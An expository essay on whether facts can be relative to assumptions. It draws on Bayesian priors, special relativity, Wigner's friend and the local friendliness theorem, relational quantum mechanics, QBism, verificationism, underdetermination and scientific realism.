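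Frames also give definite answers, while priors usually give only probabilities. In Otto's frame, B flashes first. Vera's prior gave even odds on grains, so it is unclear whether there were grains relative to her prior. Suppose we count anything with a probability above 0.99 as a fact relative to a prior. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. For each ticket, it would then be a fact relative to the prior that it loses, but it would also be a fact that one of them wins.

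### Converting and rating

Exact transformations connect reference frames, and in one respect the same is true of priors. As long as Vera and Otto agree about the Bayes factors, his odds on grains are always a thousandth of hers, so either can work out the other's opinion. But this factor of a thousand is just the difference between their starting opinions about grains, and they can't use it to work out how their opinions differ on any other subject. Between two frames in the simple arrangement of the flashes, by contrast, the speed v is enough to convert the times and distances of every pair of events, and the observers can measure v. Hofweber and Lange note that further equations convert other quantities, such as electric fields.

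The conversions also have different results. A Lorentz transformation turns a true description of the flashes in Vera's frame into a true one in Otto's. Hofweber and Lange say that on the standard interpretation the two descriptions are equally accurate. The factor of a thousand turns a true statement of Vera's odds into a true statement of Otto's, but it doesn't establish whether either of them is right about grains.

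Priors can differ in how well they predict, but reference frames can't, because descriptions in different frames agree about what every instrument will register. The coin in the earlier example landed heads in three of its first ten tosses. Vera's even prior, Beta(1, 1), gave the exact sequence of results a probability of 1 in 1,320, while Otto's Beta(90, 10) prior gave it about 1 in 3.6 million. Her prior made the sequence about 2,700 times more probable than his did, and anyone can check this whatever their own prior. Expecting her prior to keep predicting better, however, is an induction.

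A relativist might answer that the coin is an easy case. If the hypotheses about grains are empirically equivalent, neither physicist's odds on them can lead to a better predictive record. Priors most resemble reference frames in this case, but we treat two frames equally because the descriptions in both are true. The only reason to treat two priors with the same record equally may be that we cannot use the data to choose between them. The dispute is over whether there is any further reason.

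### What could stay the same between priors

If priors were like reference frames, we might expect there to be a quantity that everyone agrees on whatever their prior, just as observers in all frames agree on the spacetime interval. The Bayes factor is a natural candidate, since Vera and Otto agreed on it despite their different odds. But they could agree only because each hypothesis gave their measurements a definite probability.

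Many hypotheses are composite, meaning that they cover several possibilities with different likelihoods. "There are grains" is composite if grains might be large or small. Its likelihood is then an average, weighted by the credence that a person gives to each size if there are grains:

P(E | grains) = P(E | large) × P(large | grains) + P(E | small) × P(small | grains)

Suppose a detector clicks with probability 0.8 if there are large grains, 0.1 if there are small ones and 0.2 if there are none. Vera thinks that grains, if they exist, are as likely to be large as small. For her, the probability of a click given grains is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the Bayes factor for grains over no grains is 0.45/0.2 = 2.25. Otto thinks that grains, if they exist, have only a one in ten chance of being large. For him, the probability is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so the Bayes factor is 0.17/0.2 = 0.85. The same click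 is therefore evidence for grains for Vera and against them for Otto, even though they agree about how the detector works.

More clicks and silences would not remove this difference completely. If there are large grains, the possibility of small ones eventually stops mattering, and both Bayes factors grow without limit. But Vera's remains about five times Otto's, because she gave large grains five times the share of her credence in grains that Otto did.

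People with different priors who accept the detector's probabilities still agree that a click favours large grains over none by a factor of four, and none over small grains by a factor of two. The Bayes factor for "there are grains" must therefore lie between 0.5 and 4, whatever credences a person gives to the sizes. If every possible grain size made a click more probable than the absence of grains did, everyone with coherent priors would agree that a click supports grains.

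Even a Bayes factor that is the same for everyone is a poor counterpart to the interval. The interval is a fact about the flashes, and each frame divides it differently into time and distance. A Bayes factor measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, which isn't enough to calculate how probable either hypothesis is. A realist could say that the real invariant is whether space contains grains, since neither person's opinion affects that. But a relativist would deny this claim, so it can't serve as independent evidence that priors have a common subject.

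In *Invariances*, Robert Nozick based a theory of objectivity on invariance. He thought that an objective fact is accessible from different angles, that people can agree about it, and that it holds whatever they believe or hope. He meant its invariance under certain transformations to explain all three features. By this standard, the spacetime interval between two flashes is more objective than the time between them.

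McGinn objected, in The New York Review of Books, that times and distances are not subjective just because they depend on a frame, since they don't depend on anyone's mind and anybody can measure them. It is also unclear which transformations are supposed to matter. Nozick's examples include a bottle whose shape and colour stay the same when someone moves it. But one could also dent or paint the bottle without moving it, and this would not show that its position is objective and its shape and colour subjective. McGinn accepts a narrower point about temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and the choice between the numbers belongs to our system of description.

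McGinn's objection seems right about frames, and it shows how little the comparison with physics helps someone who thinks that facts depend on our assumptions. The 0.75 seconds between the flashes depends on Otto's state of motion, which he could have without any beliefs. An unattended clock could take his place. Priors are much closer to what Nozick wanted to exclude, since they consist of somebody's beliefs or a learner's biases. His test may therefore give the right result for credences, which vary from person to person, but it doesn't follow that the things people have credences about vary too.

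### Reality as incompatible facts

The usual lesson of relativity is that an invariant reality lies behind the different frames. Kit Fine suggested an alternative, which he called fragmentalism, in 2005 as part of an argument about time. On this view, the facts in each frame are absolute, and reality contains all of them although they contradict one another. *Fragmentalism and Special Relativity* (2020) says that for a pair of events like the two flashes, it is a fact without qualification that they are simultaneous, that the first is later than the second, and that the first is earlier.

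Fine avoids outright contradiction by denying that two facts can always be combined into one. A fragment is a largest possible collection of facts that all cohere with one another. In one fragment a sheet of paper is square, and in another it is oblong. No fragment contains both facts, and none is more real than the rest.

Fine's view may appeal to someone who thinks that Vera and Otto are both right, because it lets incompatible claims be true without turning either into a claim about somebody's perspective. It differs from relativism, on which facts hold only relative to a parameter, because Fine thinks that making such facts relative would destroy them.

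Hofweber and Lange object that fragmentalism leaves the Lorentz transformations unexplained. They argue by comparing likelihoods. Laws connecting the frames are probable if the frames are different views of one spacetime, but improbable if each fragment is a separate and equally fundamental part of reality, so the existence of such laws is evidence for a common reality. The objection resembles the one against Lorentz, whose theory also left a coincidence unexplained. Its strength depends partly on one's prior, though, because fragmentalism is a composite hypothesis that allows fragments to be related in many ways without specifying how probable each one is.

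Lipman replies that the objection targets an inessential part of the view. One could perhaps hold that the facts in each frame are real without holding that they are fundamental. He claims only that fragmentalism is worth taking seriously, not that it is better than the standard interpretation. One attraction is that it lets people take their observations at face value. Each of the two people in the space shuttles observes that their own shuttle is at rest and the other is moving, and neither has good reason to discredit the other's observation.

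Vera and Otto have no such conflicting observations to reconcile in their dispute about grains. A fragment of reality without grains would vindicate only the odds Otto began with, not anything he had seen.

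## Facts relative to an observer in quantum theory

In quantum theory, two observers may give conflicting accounts of the same events without either having made a mistake, which doesn't happen in the dispute about grains. If some physical facts hold only relative to an observer, then relative facts are at least possible, and a relativist about priors might hope to use this to support their view.

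### The friend in the sealed laboratory

Physicists use quantum states to predict the results of measurements. When someone measures an electron's spin along a given axis, the result is always either up or down. Beforehand, the electron can be in a superposition of the two, written

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩.

The Born rule gives a probability of |a|² for finding the spin up and |b|² for finding it down. An electron in a superposition differs from one whose spin is already up or down but unknown, because the two parts of a superposition can interfere like overlapping waves, and experiments detect this interference.

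Textbooks give two rules for how a quantum state changes. Under the first, called unitary evolution, the state of an isolated system changes smoothly and reversibly, which preserves superpositions. Under the second, called collapse, the state jumps when someone measures the system to the one that matches the result. Neither rule specifies which physical processes count as measurements.

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner described a case in which the rules conflict. Suppose that Vera is in a sealed laboratory and measures an electron whose spin is an equal superposition of up and down. She sees "up" and, by the collapse rule, assigns the electron the state |up⟩. Otto, who plays Wigner's part, stands outside and treats the whole laboratory, including Vera, as an isolated system. By the other rule, he assigns it the state

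( |Vera saw up⟩|up⟩ + |Vera saw down⟩|down⟩ ) / √2,

which contains both results and favours neither.

Otto's state makes a different prediction than mere ignorance of the outcome would. *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* (Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues, 2019) describes a measurement on the whole laboratory that would test for this superposition. If Otto's state is right, the test succeeds every time. If the laboratory were already in one of the two definite states, with even odds, the test would succeed only half the time. Nobody could control a room containing a person precisely enough to do this, but it might be possible if the friend were an artificial intelligence running on a large quantum computer. *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol by which Wigner could use the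 friend's laboratory as a quantum computer.

The thought experiment alone does not show that facts are relative. Adlam (2025), in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?*, points out that a quantum state might describe how a system would respond to a particular observer rather than its actual condition. Vera and Otto would then each assign a state that correctly predicts their own measurements, and it could still be an absolute fact that Vera saw "up".

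### The local friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this absolute fact harder to defend. In its simplest version, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Vera in her laboratory and the other to Bob, who is far away. Vera always makes the same measurement. Otto then chooses either to ask Vera what she saw and adopt her result as his own, or to reverse everything that has happened in the laboratory, which erases her memory, and measure the particle himself in another direction. Bob chooses between two measurements of his particle. Every result is either +1 or −1.

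The theorem has three assumptions, which together go by the name of local friendliness:

- Observed events are absolute. Vera's result has a single value in every run, relative to nobody, even in the runs where Otto erases it.
- Otto and Bob can choose freely, so their choices are uncorrelated with anything relevant that happened earlier.
- Influences are local, so neither man's choice affects the other's distant result.

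Suppose we want Bob's result to differ from Vera's when he makes his first measurement and to match hers when he makes his second. We also want it to differ from the result of Otto's own measurement in both cases. Local friendliness implies that the four success rates add up to at most 3. Let p₁ and p₂ be Bob's chances of matching Vera with his first and second measurements, and let d = p₂ − p₁. The comparisons with Vera succeed at rates 1 − p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1 + d. The comparisons with Otto succeed when Bob's result is the opposite of Otto's. But Otto's chance of matching Vera can't change with Bob's choice of measurement, while Bob's changes by d, so these two rates add up to at most 2 − |d|. The total is therefore at most 3, an average of 75%.

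Physicists usually write the result as an inequality. Let A₁ be the result Otto gets by asking Vera, A₂ the result of his own measurement, and B₁ and B₂ the results of Bob's two measurements. If ⟨AB⟩ is how often two results match minus how often they differ, then

−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2.

With suitably chosen directions, quantum theory predicts a value of 2√2, or about 2.83, so each comparison succeeds about 85% of the time. If quantum theory is right about this experiment, at least one of the assumptions is false. The prediction depends on the further assumption that closed systems evolve unitarily even when they contain observers, which *Connecting extended Wigner's friend arguments and noncontextuality* (2024) lists explicitly.

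This inequality has the same form as one that follows from John Bell's theorem of 1964, and experiments have violated Bell's inequalities many times. But Bell's derivation needs an additional premise, for example that hidden variables fix the results of all measurements in advance, including those nobody makes. One can reject that premise by holding that unperformed experiments have no results. That reply doesn't work here, because Vera did perform her experiment. The inequalities themselves also differ when Otto and Bob each have three measurements to choose from. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), some correlations then violate Bell's inequalities but are still compatible with local friendliness.

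### What has stood in for the friend

Bong and colleagues tested the three-measurement version with pairs of photons. In place of each friend, they used a photon's path through the apparatus, which depended on its polarization and so recorded it. Inserting a mirror revealed the path, which corresponded to asking the friend. Without the mirror, the paths recombined and the record disappeared. As they made the entanglement purer, the results first violated a Bell inequality while satisfying all 932 local friendliness inequalities, then violated some of those too.

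When the observer is only a photon's path, anyone who wants to keep all three assumptions can say that nothing inside the apparatus observed anything, so there was no observed event to be absolute or relative. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, took a step towards closing this loophole. On an IBM quantum computer, they built friends that act on what they record. The simplest friend sets a switch according to its result. The most elaborate uses its first result to decide whether to bet 1/4 or 3/4 of a unit on a second, following odds that the experimenters had worked out from the Born rule. Local friendliness allows a score of at most 2. The simplest friend scored 2.47 and the betting one 2.31, and both exceeded the limit by much more than the statistical error.

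The scores fell as the friends became more complex. Noise in the hardware can explain this, but Laux and Cavalcanti could not rule out that complexity itself has an effect. Such an effect would matter a great deal, since Wigner thought that new physics might begin with observers. They also ran their experiment on a single chip, while a conclusive test of their longest circuit would need the two sides to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. An earlier proposal would use a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer as the friend. Laux and Cavalcanti think that quantum computers are now much further from what this would require than AI is.

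### Interpretations that make facts relative

If the quantum predictions hold for real observers, one response is to give up absolute events. In *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Rovelli explicitly modelled his interpretation on special relativity. He suggested that quantum theory seems unreasonable because people assume that physical quantities have values independently of any observer, just as Lorentz's equations seemed unreasonable until Einstein gave up absolute simultaneity. He counts any physical system as an observer, even a table lamp, in the sense that a hand has a speed relative to the lamp. On this view, the electron's spin is up relative to Vera, but it has no definite value relative to Otto until he interacts with her or the electron.

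Di Biagio and Rovelli (2025), in *Relative Information, Relative Facts*, make this more precise. The value of one variable is a fact relative to a second variable if, given the second, the first has some value with probability 1. For instance, if Robert never goes anywhere without his phone, his location is a fact relative to his phone. They conclude that "there are no perspective-independent facts", and they think asking what Vera really saw is meaningless, like asking which distant events are really simultaneous.

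The comparison with relativity holds in one respect. Rovelli (2024), in *Can Alice do science and have friends, in a relational quantum world?*, says that the probability of finding spin up along one axis, given that it was up along another, is absolute. These probabilities could correspond to the spacetime interval. But nothing corresponds to the Lorentz transformations. Otto's state for the laboratory is the same whether Vera saw "up" or "down", so he can't calculate her result from it. *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013) calls Rovelli's relativization much more radical than Einstein's, because it applies to whether a quantity has a definite value at all.

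QBism, originally short for Quantum Bayesianism, starts from de Finetti's view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Fuchs (2023), in *QBism, Where Next?*, treats a quantum state as an agent's judgment about what they will experience if they act on the world in a certain way. Agents use quantum theory as a guide to making these judgments consistently, not as a direct description of the world. Vera's and Otto's states are therefore no more rival descriptions "competing for objective truth", as *Perspectival Quantum Realism* (2022) puts it, than two gamblers' odds are. Measurement results are also personal, since they are experiences of the agent who acts. DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020), in *Respecting One's Fellow*, insist that this holds equally for both people. When Otto acts on the laboratory, Vera can regard the same event as her own action on him.

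QBists believe in a world outside the agent but have not yet worked out what it is like. Fuchs admits that even they have only "the thinnest glimmer" of it.

### Interpretations that keep absolute facts

The theorem doesn't force anyone to accept relative facts, but each way of avoiding them requires giving up something else. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the universe has an absolute quantum state that never collapses. Both possible results of Vera's measurement occur, in different branches, with a version of her in each. Everett therefore keeps an absolute reality but gives up the claim that her measurement had a single result. For this reason, Bong and colleagues class his view with those that reject absolute events. Adlam adds that no observer inside the universe could access its absolute state.

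In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. Vera therefore gets a single, absolute result, but the theory violates locality. In its usual form, it also needs a preferred reference frame, much as Lorentz's theory did.

Objective collapse theories change the equations so that large superpositions collapse on their own. Vera sees one result, and Otto is wrong to assign a superposition. If these theories are right, his test would fail for a large enough laboratory, so experiments could in principle decide against them, although the photon experiment did not bear on this. Müller (2025) notes a continuing debate over whether either collapse theories or de Broglie and Bohm's theory can avoid conflict with special relativity. His paper, *Algorithmic idealism*, develops his own theory of what agents should expect to observe.

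One could also deny that Otto and Bob choose freely. Bong and colleagues knew of no such theory that reproduced all the predictions of quantum theory.

### Whether observers could compare notes

Relative facts also raise a problem about evidence. Suppose Otto opens the laboratory and Vera tells him that she saw "up". In the original relational theory, what he hears is a fact relative to him. If he also measures the electron, his result will agree with her report. But nothing in the theory guarantees that the report matches what Vera saw from her own perspective, and under the theory the question of whether they match is meaningless. Adlam and Rovelli (2022), in *Information is Physical*, argue that this would undermine the evidence for the theory itself, because nobody could find out what anyone else had observed, or even confirm that their own memories matched their past observations.

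They therefore add a postulate of cross-perspective links. If Vera measures something and nothing destroys her record of it, anyone who later measures that record in the right way will get the same result. This restores communication, but it makes Vera's observation an absolute event that others can discover, leaving only quantum states relative.

Markiewicz and Żukowski (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics with Cross-Perspective Links Postulate*, object that the postulate makes Vera's result a hidden variable, since her result determines what Otto will find but is missing from his state. They conclude that the amended theory is inconsistent. Adlam considers a similar worry and replies that over many repetitions Otto would still get exactly the statistics his state predicts. That seems enough to avoid a contradiction with his observations, if one accepts that his state doesn't describe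 each run completely. *The De-Relationalizing of Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2022) objects instead that the postulate contributes nothing to deriving quantum theory from simple principles, which was one of Rovelli's original aims.

Rovelli now prefers a weaker reading, on which the links hold only within each perspective. He compares his critics to someone who learns from Copernicus that the sun doesn't move and concludes that there are no sunrises. Science needs reports that people can rely on. If Vera reports "up", Otto can count on finding "up" himself, and each can tell the other about laws of nature, which Rovelli takes to be absolute. So science could carry on in such a world much as it does now. But this may not answer the objection about evidence, because Otto expects the same laws to hold for Vera only if he already accepts the theory's assumption that other observers are like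 him.

### Relative to a system, not to a prior

Even if the relational view is right, it does not make facts relative to anyone's assumptions. In the dispute about grains, Vera and Otto have the same data and different priors. In the sealed laboratory they could have the same prior, and the spin would still be definite relative to her and indefinite relative to him, because she has interacted with the electron and he has not. In Rovelli's theory there are even facts relative to a table lamp, which has no prior.

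In *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022) prove a version of the theorem that refers only to which events are possible. The case against absolute events therefore doesn't depend on how people assign probabilities.

Di Biagio and Rovelli define relative facts in terms of probability, but they take quantum states to encode physical relations between systems, not merely somebody's beliefs, so these facts need not depend on anyone's priors. The correlation between the electron and Vera's memory exists whatever Otto thinks about it. Rovelli also treats the laws of nature as absolute, so his theory gives no reason to think that a law making space grainy would hold for Vera but not for Otto.

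QBism comes closer to what a relativist about priors wants, because two QBists with different priors may assign different states to the same electron after the same experiences. Yet Fuchs holds that even a probability of 1 is only an agent's judgment and does not determine any fact about the world, so an agent who is certain of seeing "up" may still see "down".

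## Instrumentalism and the demand that claims be testable

QBists use quantum theory to decide what to expect, not to describe the world directly. This use of theories is much older than quantum physics. Cardinal Bellarmine was prepared to accept Copernicus's system, in which the planets orbit the sun, as a useful instrument for astronomers, while Galileo insisted that they really do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* traces the debate over scientific realism to that period. People often fail to distinguish three of the positions that resemble Bellarmine's.

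Instrumentalism is the view that theories are only tools for prediction. An instrumentalist would tell Vera and Otto to use whichever picture of space makes their calculations easier. That advice leaves open whether space has grains, just as a railway diagram can be useful without showing how the tracks curve.

Verificationism is the view that a statement has no meaning if no possible observation could count for or against it. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, made it famous. If no observation could bear on whether there are grains, a verificationist would say that Vera and Otto have nothing to disagree about.

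Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning everything they imply about observable things is true, whether or not anyone ever observes them. But he reads theories literally, so he thinks at most one of Vera and Otto is right about grains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this is a view about the aim of science, not about what people should believe. Vera could be a constructive empiricist and still believe in grains, as long as she admitted that science doesn't require her to.

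Of the three, only verificationism denies that there is a fact of the matter. Some instrumentalists have also said that statements about unobservable things are neither true nor false, but a theory's usefulness is no reason to think so, so they need a further argument, usually a verificationist one.

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could see it without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify, because an astronaut could get close enough to see them, but electrons do not. His critics ask why someone may infer mice from droppings and scratching noises but not electrons from the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber. He concedes that believing a theory is empirically adequate also goes beyond the evidence, but he argues that this is less risky than believing the theory is true, and that accepting the smaller risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept the larger one. This is a reasonable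 defence of caution, but it doesn't support the idea that there are no facts about unobservable things.

### Whether untestable claims mean anything

The positivists never found a satisfactory way to state their principle. If a statement is meaningful only when observation could conclusively verify it, then "all emeralds are green" is meaningless, since nobody can check every emerald. In 1936 A. J. Ayer tried a looser test. A statement passes if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves. But nonsense can pass this test. "The number seven is jealous" and the premise "if the number seven is jealous, this emerald is green" together imply that the emerald is green, which the premise alone does not. Ayer revised the test, but the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost any statement passed the new version too.

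*The Short Case for Verificationism*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, defends a view that, according to *Logical Positivism*, may no longer have "a single living defender". In an earlier post, the same writer argued that "exists" adds nothing to what anyone should expect to experience. Suppose someone describes a world in detail, explains that nothing in it could ever affect ours, and then adds that it really exists. The addition changes no prediction, and the writer found nobody who could explain what it means. The writer then says the same about our own world. On this view, "electrons exist" is harmless as shorthand for "I expect experiences that fit a model with electrons in it", but it has no further meaning.

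Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, also wants beliefs to connect with experience. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, he imagines a student who learns for a quiz that a certain novelist is "retropositional" but gains no expectations about the novels from it. Yet he has defended some untestable claims as meaningful, such as that a chocolate cake once appeared at the centre of the sun and vanished a second later. He argues that we learned what cakes, places and times are from cases we can check, so we understand the combination.

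In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, he also explains why he needs the word "reality" as well as "belief". His beliefs determine what he predicts, but "only reality gets to determine my experimental results". Someone who steps off a cliff convinced that they can fly will still fall. A verificationist can reply that "reality" is just a convenient name for whichever beliefs would never lead to a surprise. But that doesn't explain why some beliefs lead to surprises and others don't. Yudkowsky's answer, that something other than belief produces the results, seems better. This answer doesn't settle the dispute about grains, because if the two hypotheses are empirically equivalent, neither physicist will ever be surprised.

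Whether something exists may also matter to what people want, even where it makes no difference to what they expect. A comment on the post *A simple sketch of how realism became unpopular* defends instrumentalism by asking what an AI's model of the world should be about. If the AI's reward depends only on what it observes, the model need only predict observations. If its designers want it to care about particular things outside itself, the model has to represent those things. The commenter concludes that it makes sense for humans to talk about both their own perceptions and the external objects they care about, such as other people. This concedes a good deal to realism. A father whose daughter leaves on a spaceship, never to be heard from again, wants her to be happy, and not just to have experiences himself that fit a model in which she is happy.

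### The argument from all possible worlds

*The Short Case for Verificationism* tries a different route. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and he calls the result the Level IV multiverse. The argument has three premises:

1. It is possible that the Level IV multiverse exists.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
3. If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we exist at the same time in worlds where they are true and worlds where they are not.

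It follows that we cannot know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful. The writer thinks such claims are meaningless anyway, but here argues against realists from their own assumptions.

Commenters objected first to the view of personal identity in premise 3. Suppose one world has grains, another has none, and each contains someone with exactly Vera's experiences. If these are two people, "there are grains" is true when one says it and false when the other does. The writer replies that we have a copy in any universe we can't rule out being in. But a copy of Vera need not be Vera, and as one commenter pointed out, a theory of the multiverse doesn't include a theory of personal identity. Even if a single Vera lived in both worlds, premise 3 would still describe one as having grains and the other as lacking them, so it relies on facts about each world that don't depend on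 her.

Another commenter asked why an improbable possibility should matter so much. The writer answered that the argument doesn't depend on probability. That is true only if knowledge requires certainty, which makes the conclusion weak, because we would then know almost nothing about anything, and the problem wouldn't be specific to claims about existence. If knowledge allows a small chance of error, someone who thinks the multiverse improbable enough can reject premise 2. The writer thinks the multiverse is simpler than almost any alternative, which would make it more probable, but this depends on how one measures simplicity.

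The most damaging objection is that a question can have an answer even if no one can find it. If Vera can't tell which of two worlds she lives in, she can't find out whether there are grains around her, but it doesn't follow that her question is meaningless. The writer replies that people expect a claim about existence to have one definite truth value, and that in the multiverse it would lack one. This reply again requires the two Veras to be one person, so the argument depends on that assumption.

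### Rival theories with the same predictions

Someone who rejects verificationism may still doubt that evidence can show which theory is true. According to the argument from underdetermination, every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. Evidence then supports both equally (in Bayesian terms, equal likelihoods leave the odds unchanged), so nobody has a reason to believe one over the other.

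De Broglie and Bohm's theory and Everett's many-worlds interpretation are an example. In both, the quantum wave never collapses, so after Vera measures a spin, the wave has a part for each result. In Everett's interpretation, both results are real. In de Broglie and Bohm's theory, the particles end up in only one part, and only that part's result occurs. If the particles' starting positions are distributed as the Born rule requires, the equations preserve that distribution, and de Broglie and Bohm's theory gives the usual quantum probabilities. Everettians have to explain why those same probabilities should guide Vera's expectations when both results occur, and critics dispute whether they have succeeded. If they have, we can't use any ordinary quantum experiment to tell the theories apart, although they disagree about whether there is one Vera after the measurement or many.

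Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories can predict exactly the same observations without being equally well supported, because one may follow from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere. An Everettian could cite the success of relativity against de Broglie and Bohm's theory, whose preferred reference frame fits badly with it. Laudan and Leplin also pointed out that theories make predictions only with the help of other assumptions, and that these assumptions change. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that particles in the early universe did not follow the Born rule. If he is right, some version of de Broglie and Bohm's theory may be testable after all.

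The claim that every theory has such a rival is hard to support. André Kukla argued that we can construct one for any theory T by supposing that T is false but everything it implies about observable things is true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that this is just Descartes's worry about a deceiving demon, which threatens scientific beliefs no more than any others. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Stanford thinks a sensible Newtonian would drop the claim about absolute velocity and keep everything else.

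John Earman has found more serious cases. Newtonian gravity can be described as a force or as a curvature of spacetime that has the same effects. General relativity also allows universes with different overall shapes that nobody inside them could tell apart, however long they observed. Earman suspects that only a lack of imagination prevents us from finding many more cases. Most philosophers of science disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, partly because all the convincing examples come from highly mathematical theories. So underdetermination is a weak reason to doubt what biologists have learned about cells, but a better reason to doubt that anyone can discover how the world fundamentally is, because that question belongs to the part of science where the examples occur.

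Poincaré used a case of this kind to argue for a stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about which geometry is correct, only a convention we choose because it makes physics simple. Suppose surveyors use light rays to measure a large triangle and find that its angles add up to 180 degrees, as Euclid's geometry requires. Space might be Euclidean and the rays straight, or space might be curved like the surface of a sphere, with a force bending the rays by just enough to hide the curvature. No measurement could decide between the two. Poincaré predicted that nobody would ever give up Euclid's geometry, but Einstein did so within a few years, because curved spacetime allowed a better theory of gravity. A conventionalist can describe this as a change of convention. But inferring that there is no fact because no measurement could settle the matter depends on verificationism, as the relativist's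 premise about priors did.

### Success and past failure

Hilary Putnam gave realists their best-known argument in the 1970s. He argued that scientific theories predict with great accuracy, often predicting things nobody had thought to look for, and that this success would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.

Van Fraassen answered with a comparison to natural selection. Mice run from cats because those that didn't run died out, and current theories succeed because scientists have discarded the ones that failed. This explains why current theories fit the evidence they were tested against, but not why they go on to make correct predictions of a completely new kind.

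Colin Howson raised a more basic objection, that the argument ignores the prior. Suppose that of 10,000 theories scientists might propose, ten are roughly true and all succeed, while one in twenty of the 9,990 false theories succeeds by luck. That gives about 500 successful false theories, so only about 2% of successful theories are true. As with Marfan syndrome, the evidence is strong, but true theories are rare to begin with. A realist has to claim that scientists propose true theories much more often than this, which someone who doubts realism will also doubt.

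History seems to support the doubters. Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, referred to nothing, such as caloric, the fluid that heat was supposed to be, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Realists reply that today's theories are better tested. Stanford therefore shifted the argument from theories to the people who invent them. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. Physicists had not thought of Newton's mechanics when they accepted Aristotle's, or of Einstein's when they accepted Newton's, although the evidence they already had would have supported the later theory too. Scientists today are probably no better at thinking of alternatives.

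These arguments are about what anyone is entitled to believe. They give little support to relativism about facts, because they rest on the premise that the old theories were wrong. If caloric had existed relative to the assumptions of eighteenth-century chemists, their theory would not have failed.

### What Perrin's experiments settled

Atoms are a good test of all these positions, because respectable scientists once regarded them as useful fictions. In 1904 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald called the atomic hypothesis "an exceedingly useful aid to instruction" and warned readers not to confuse the picture with reality. Einstein wanted facts that would settle the matter, and he found them in Brownian motion, the restless jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. If molecules cause it by striking the particles at random, then

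⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance that a particle drifts along one direction in time t, a is its radius, T is the temperature, η is the liquid's viscosity and R is a constant already known from the study of gases. N is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the particles would not drift at all. Einstein calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute, which is enough to see under a microscope.

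Jean Perrin made tiny spheres of resin, followed them through a microscope and confirmed the formula. His values for N were between about 6 and 7 × 10²³. Methods based on quite different phenomena, such as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, gave similar numbers, and Ostwald changed his mind.

Van Fraassen thinks Perrin did not establish that molecules are real. In his view, Perrin connected the theory more closely to measurement, and so showed that physicists had no use for a rival way of modelling matter. Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, replies that van Fraassen finds no fault with the experiments or the calculations, and that his objection comes from a philosophical debate that leaves the scientific work unchanged. This seems fair, but van Fraassen could accept it, since he never meant to correct Perrin's physics.

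Stanford's challenge is more direct, because Perrin might have overlooked an alternative in the way earlier scientists did. Maddy points to some differences. Perrin was testing a theory that had already worked for a century, not inventing atoms to explain Brownian motion, and the theory could have failed his test. Maxwell believed in the ether partly because he couldn't conceive of light travelling between bodies without a medium, whereas Perrin and Einstein took seriously the possibility that matter was continuous. Perrin also didn't have to believe the whole theory, which treated molecules as perfectly hard spheres. He could claim only that matter consists of particles in random motion. Maddy does not offer a full comparison with Stanford's historical cases, but her argument is convincing for that limited claim. Physicists have since revised almost everything else about atoms, but it is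 hard to imagine a discovery that would make N infinite.

Ostwald doubted that matter comes in grains much as Otto doubts that space does. Atoms were too small to see, but they could still have visible effects, and Einstein worked out what those effects would be. Before he did, it was easy to conclude that nobody could test for atoms, and anyone who declared the question meaningless in 1900 would have done so too early. Vera can hope for a similar test unless her hypothesis and Otto's are empirically equivalent.

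### Keeping the equations

Structural realism tries to do justice both to the success of science and to its past failures. John Worrall, who revived the idea in 1989, took it from Poincaré, for whom science discovers real relations between things whose nature stays hidden. Worrall's main example was the theory of light. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in the ether. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the reflected fraction is

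((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²,

where n₁ and n₂ measure how much the two materials slow light down. For air and glass these are about 1 and 1.5, so glass reflects about 4% of the light. Lorentz later derived the same formula from Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields, and it survived when physicists gave up the ether. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about how the quantities depend on one another.

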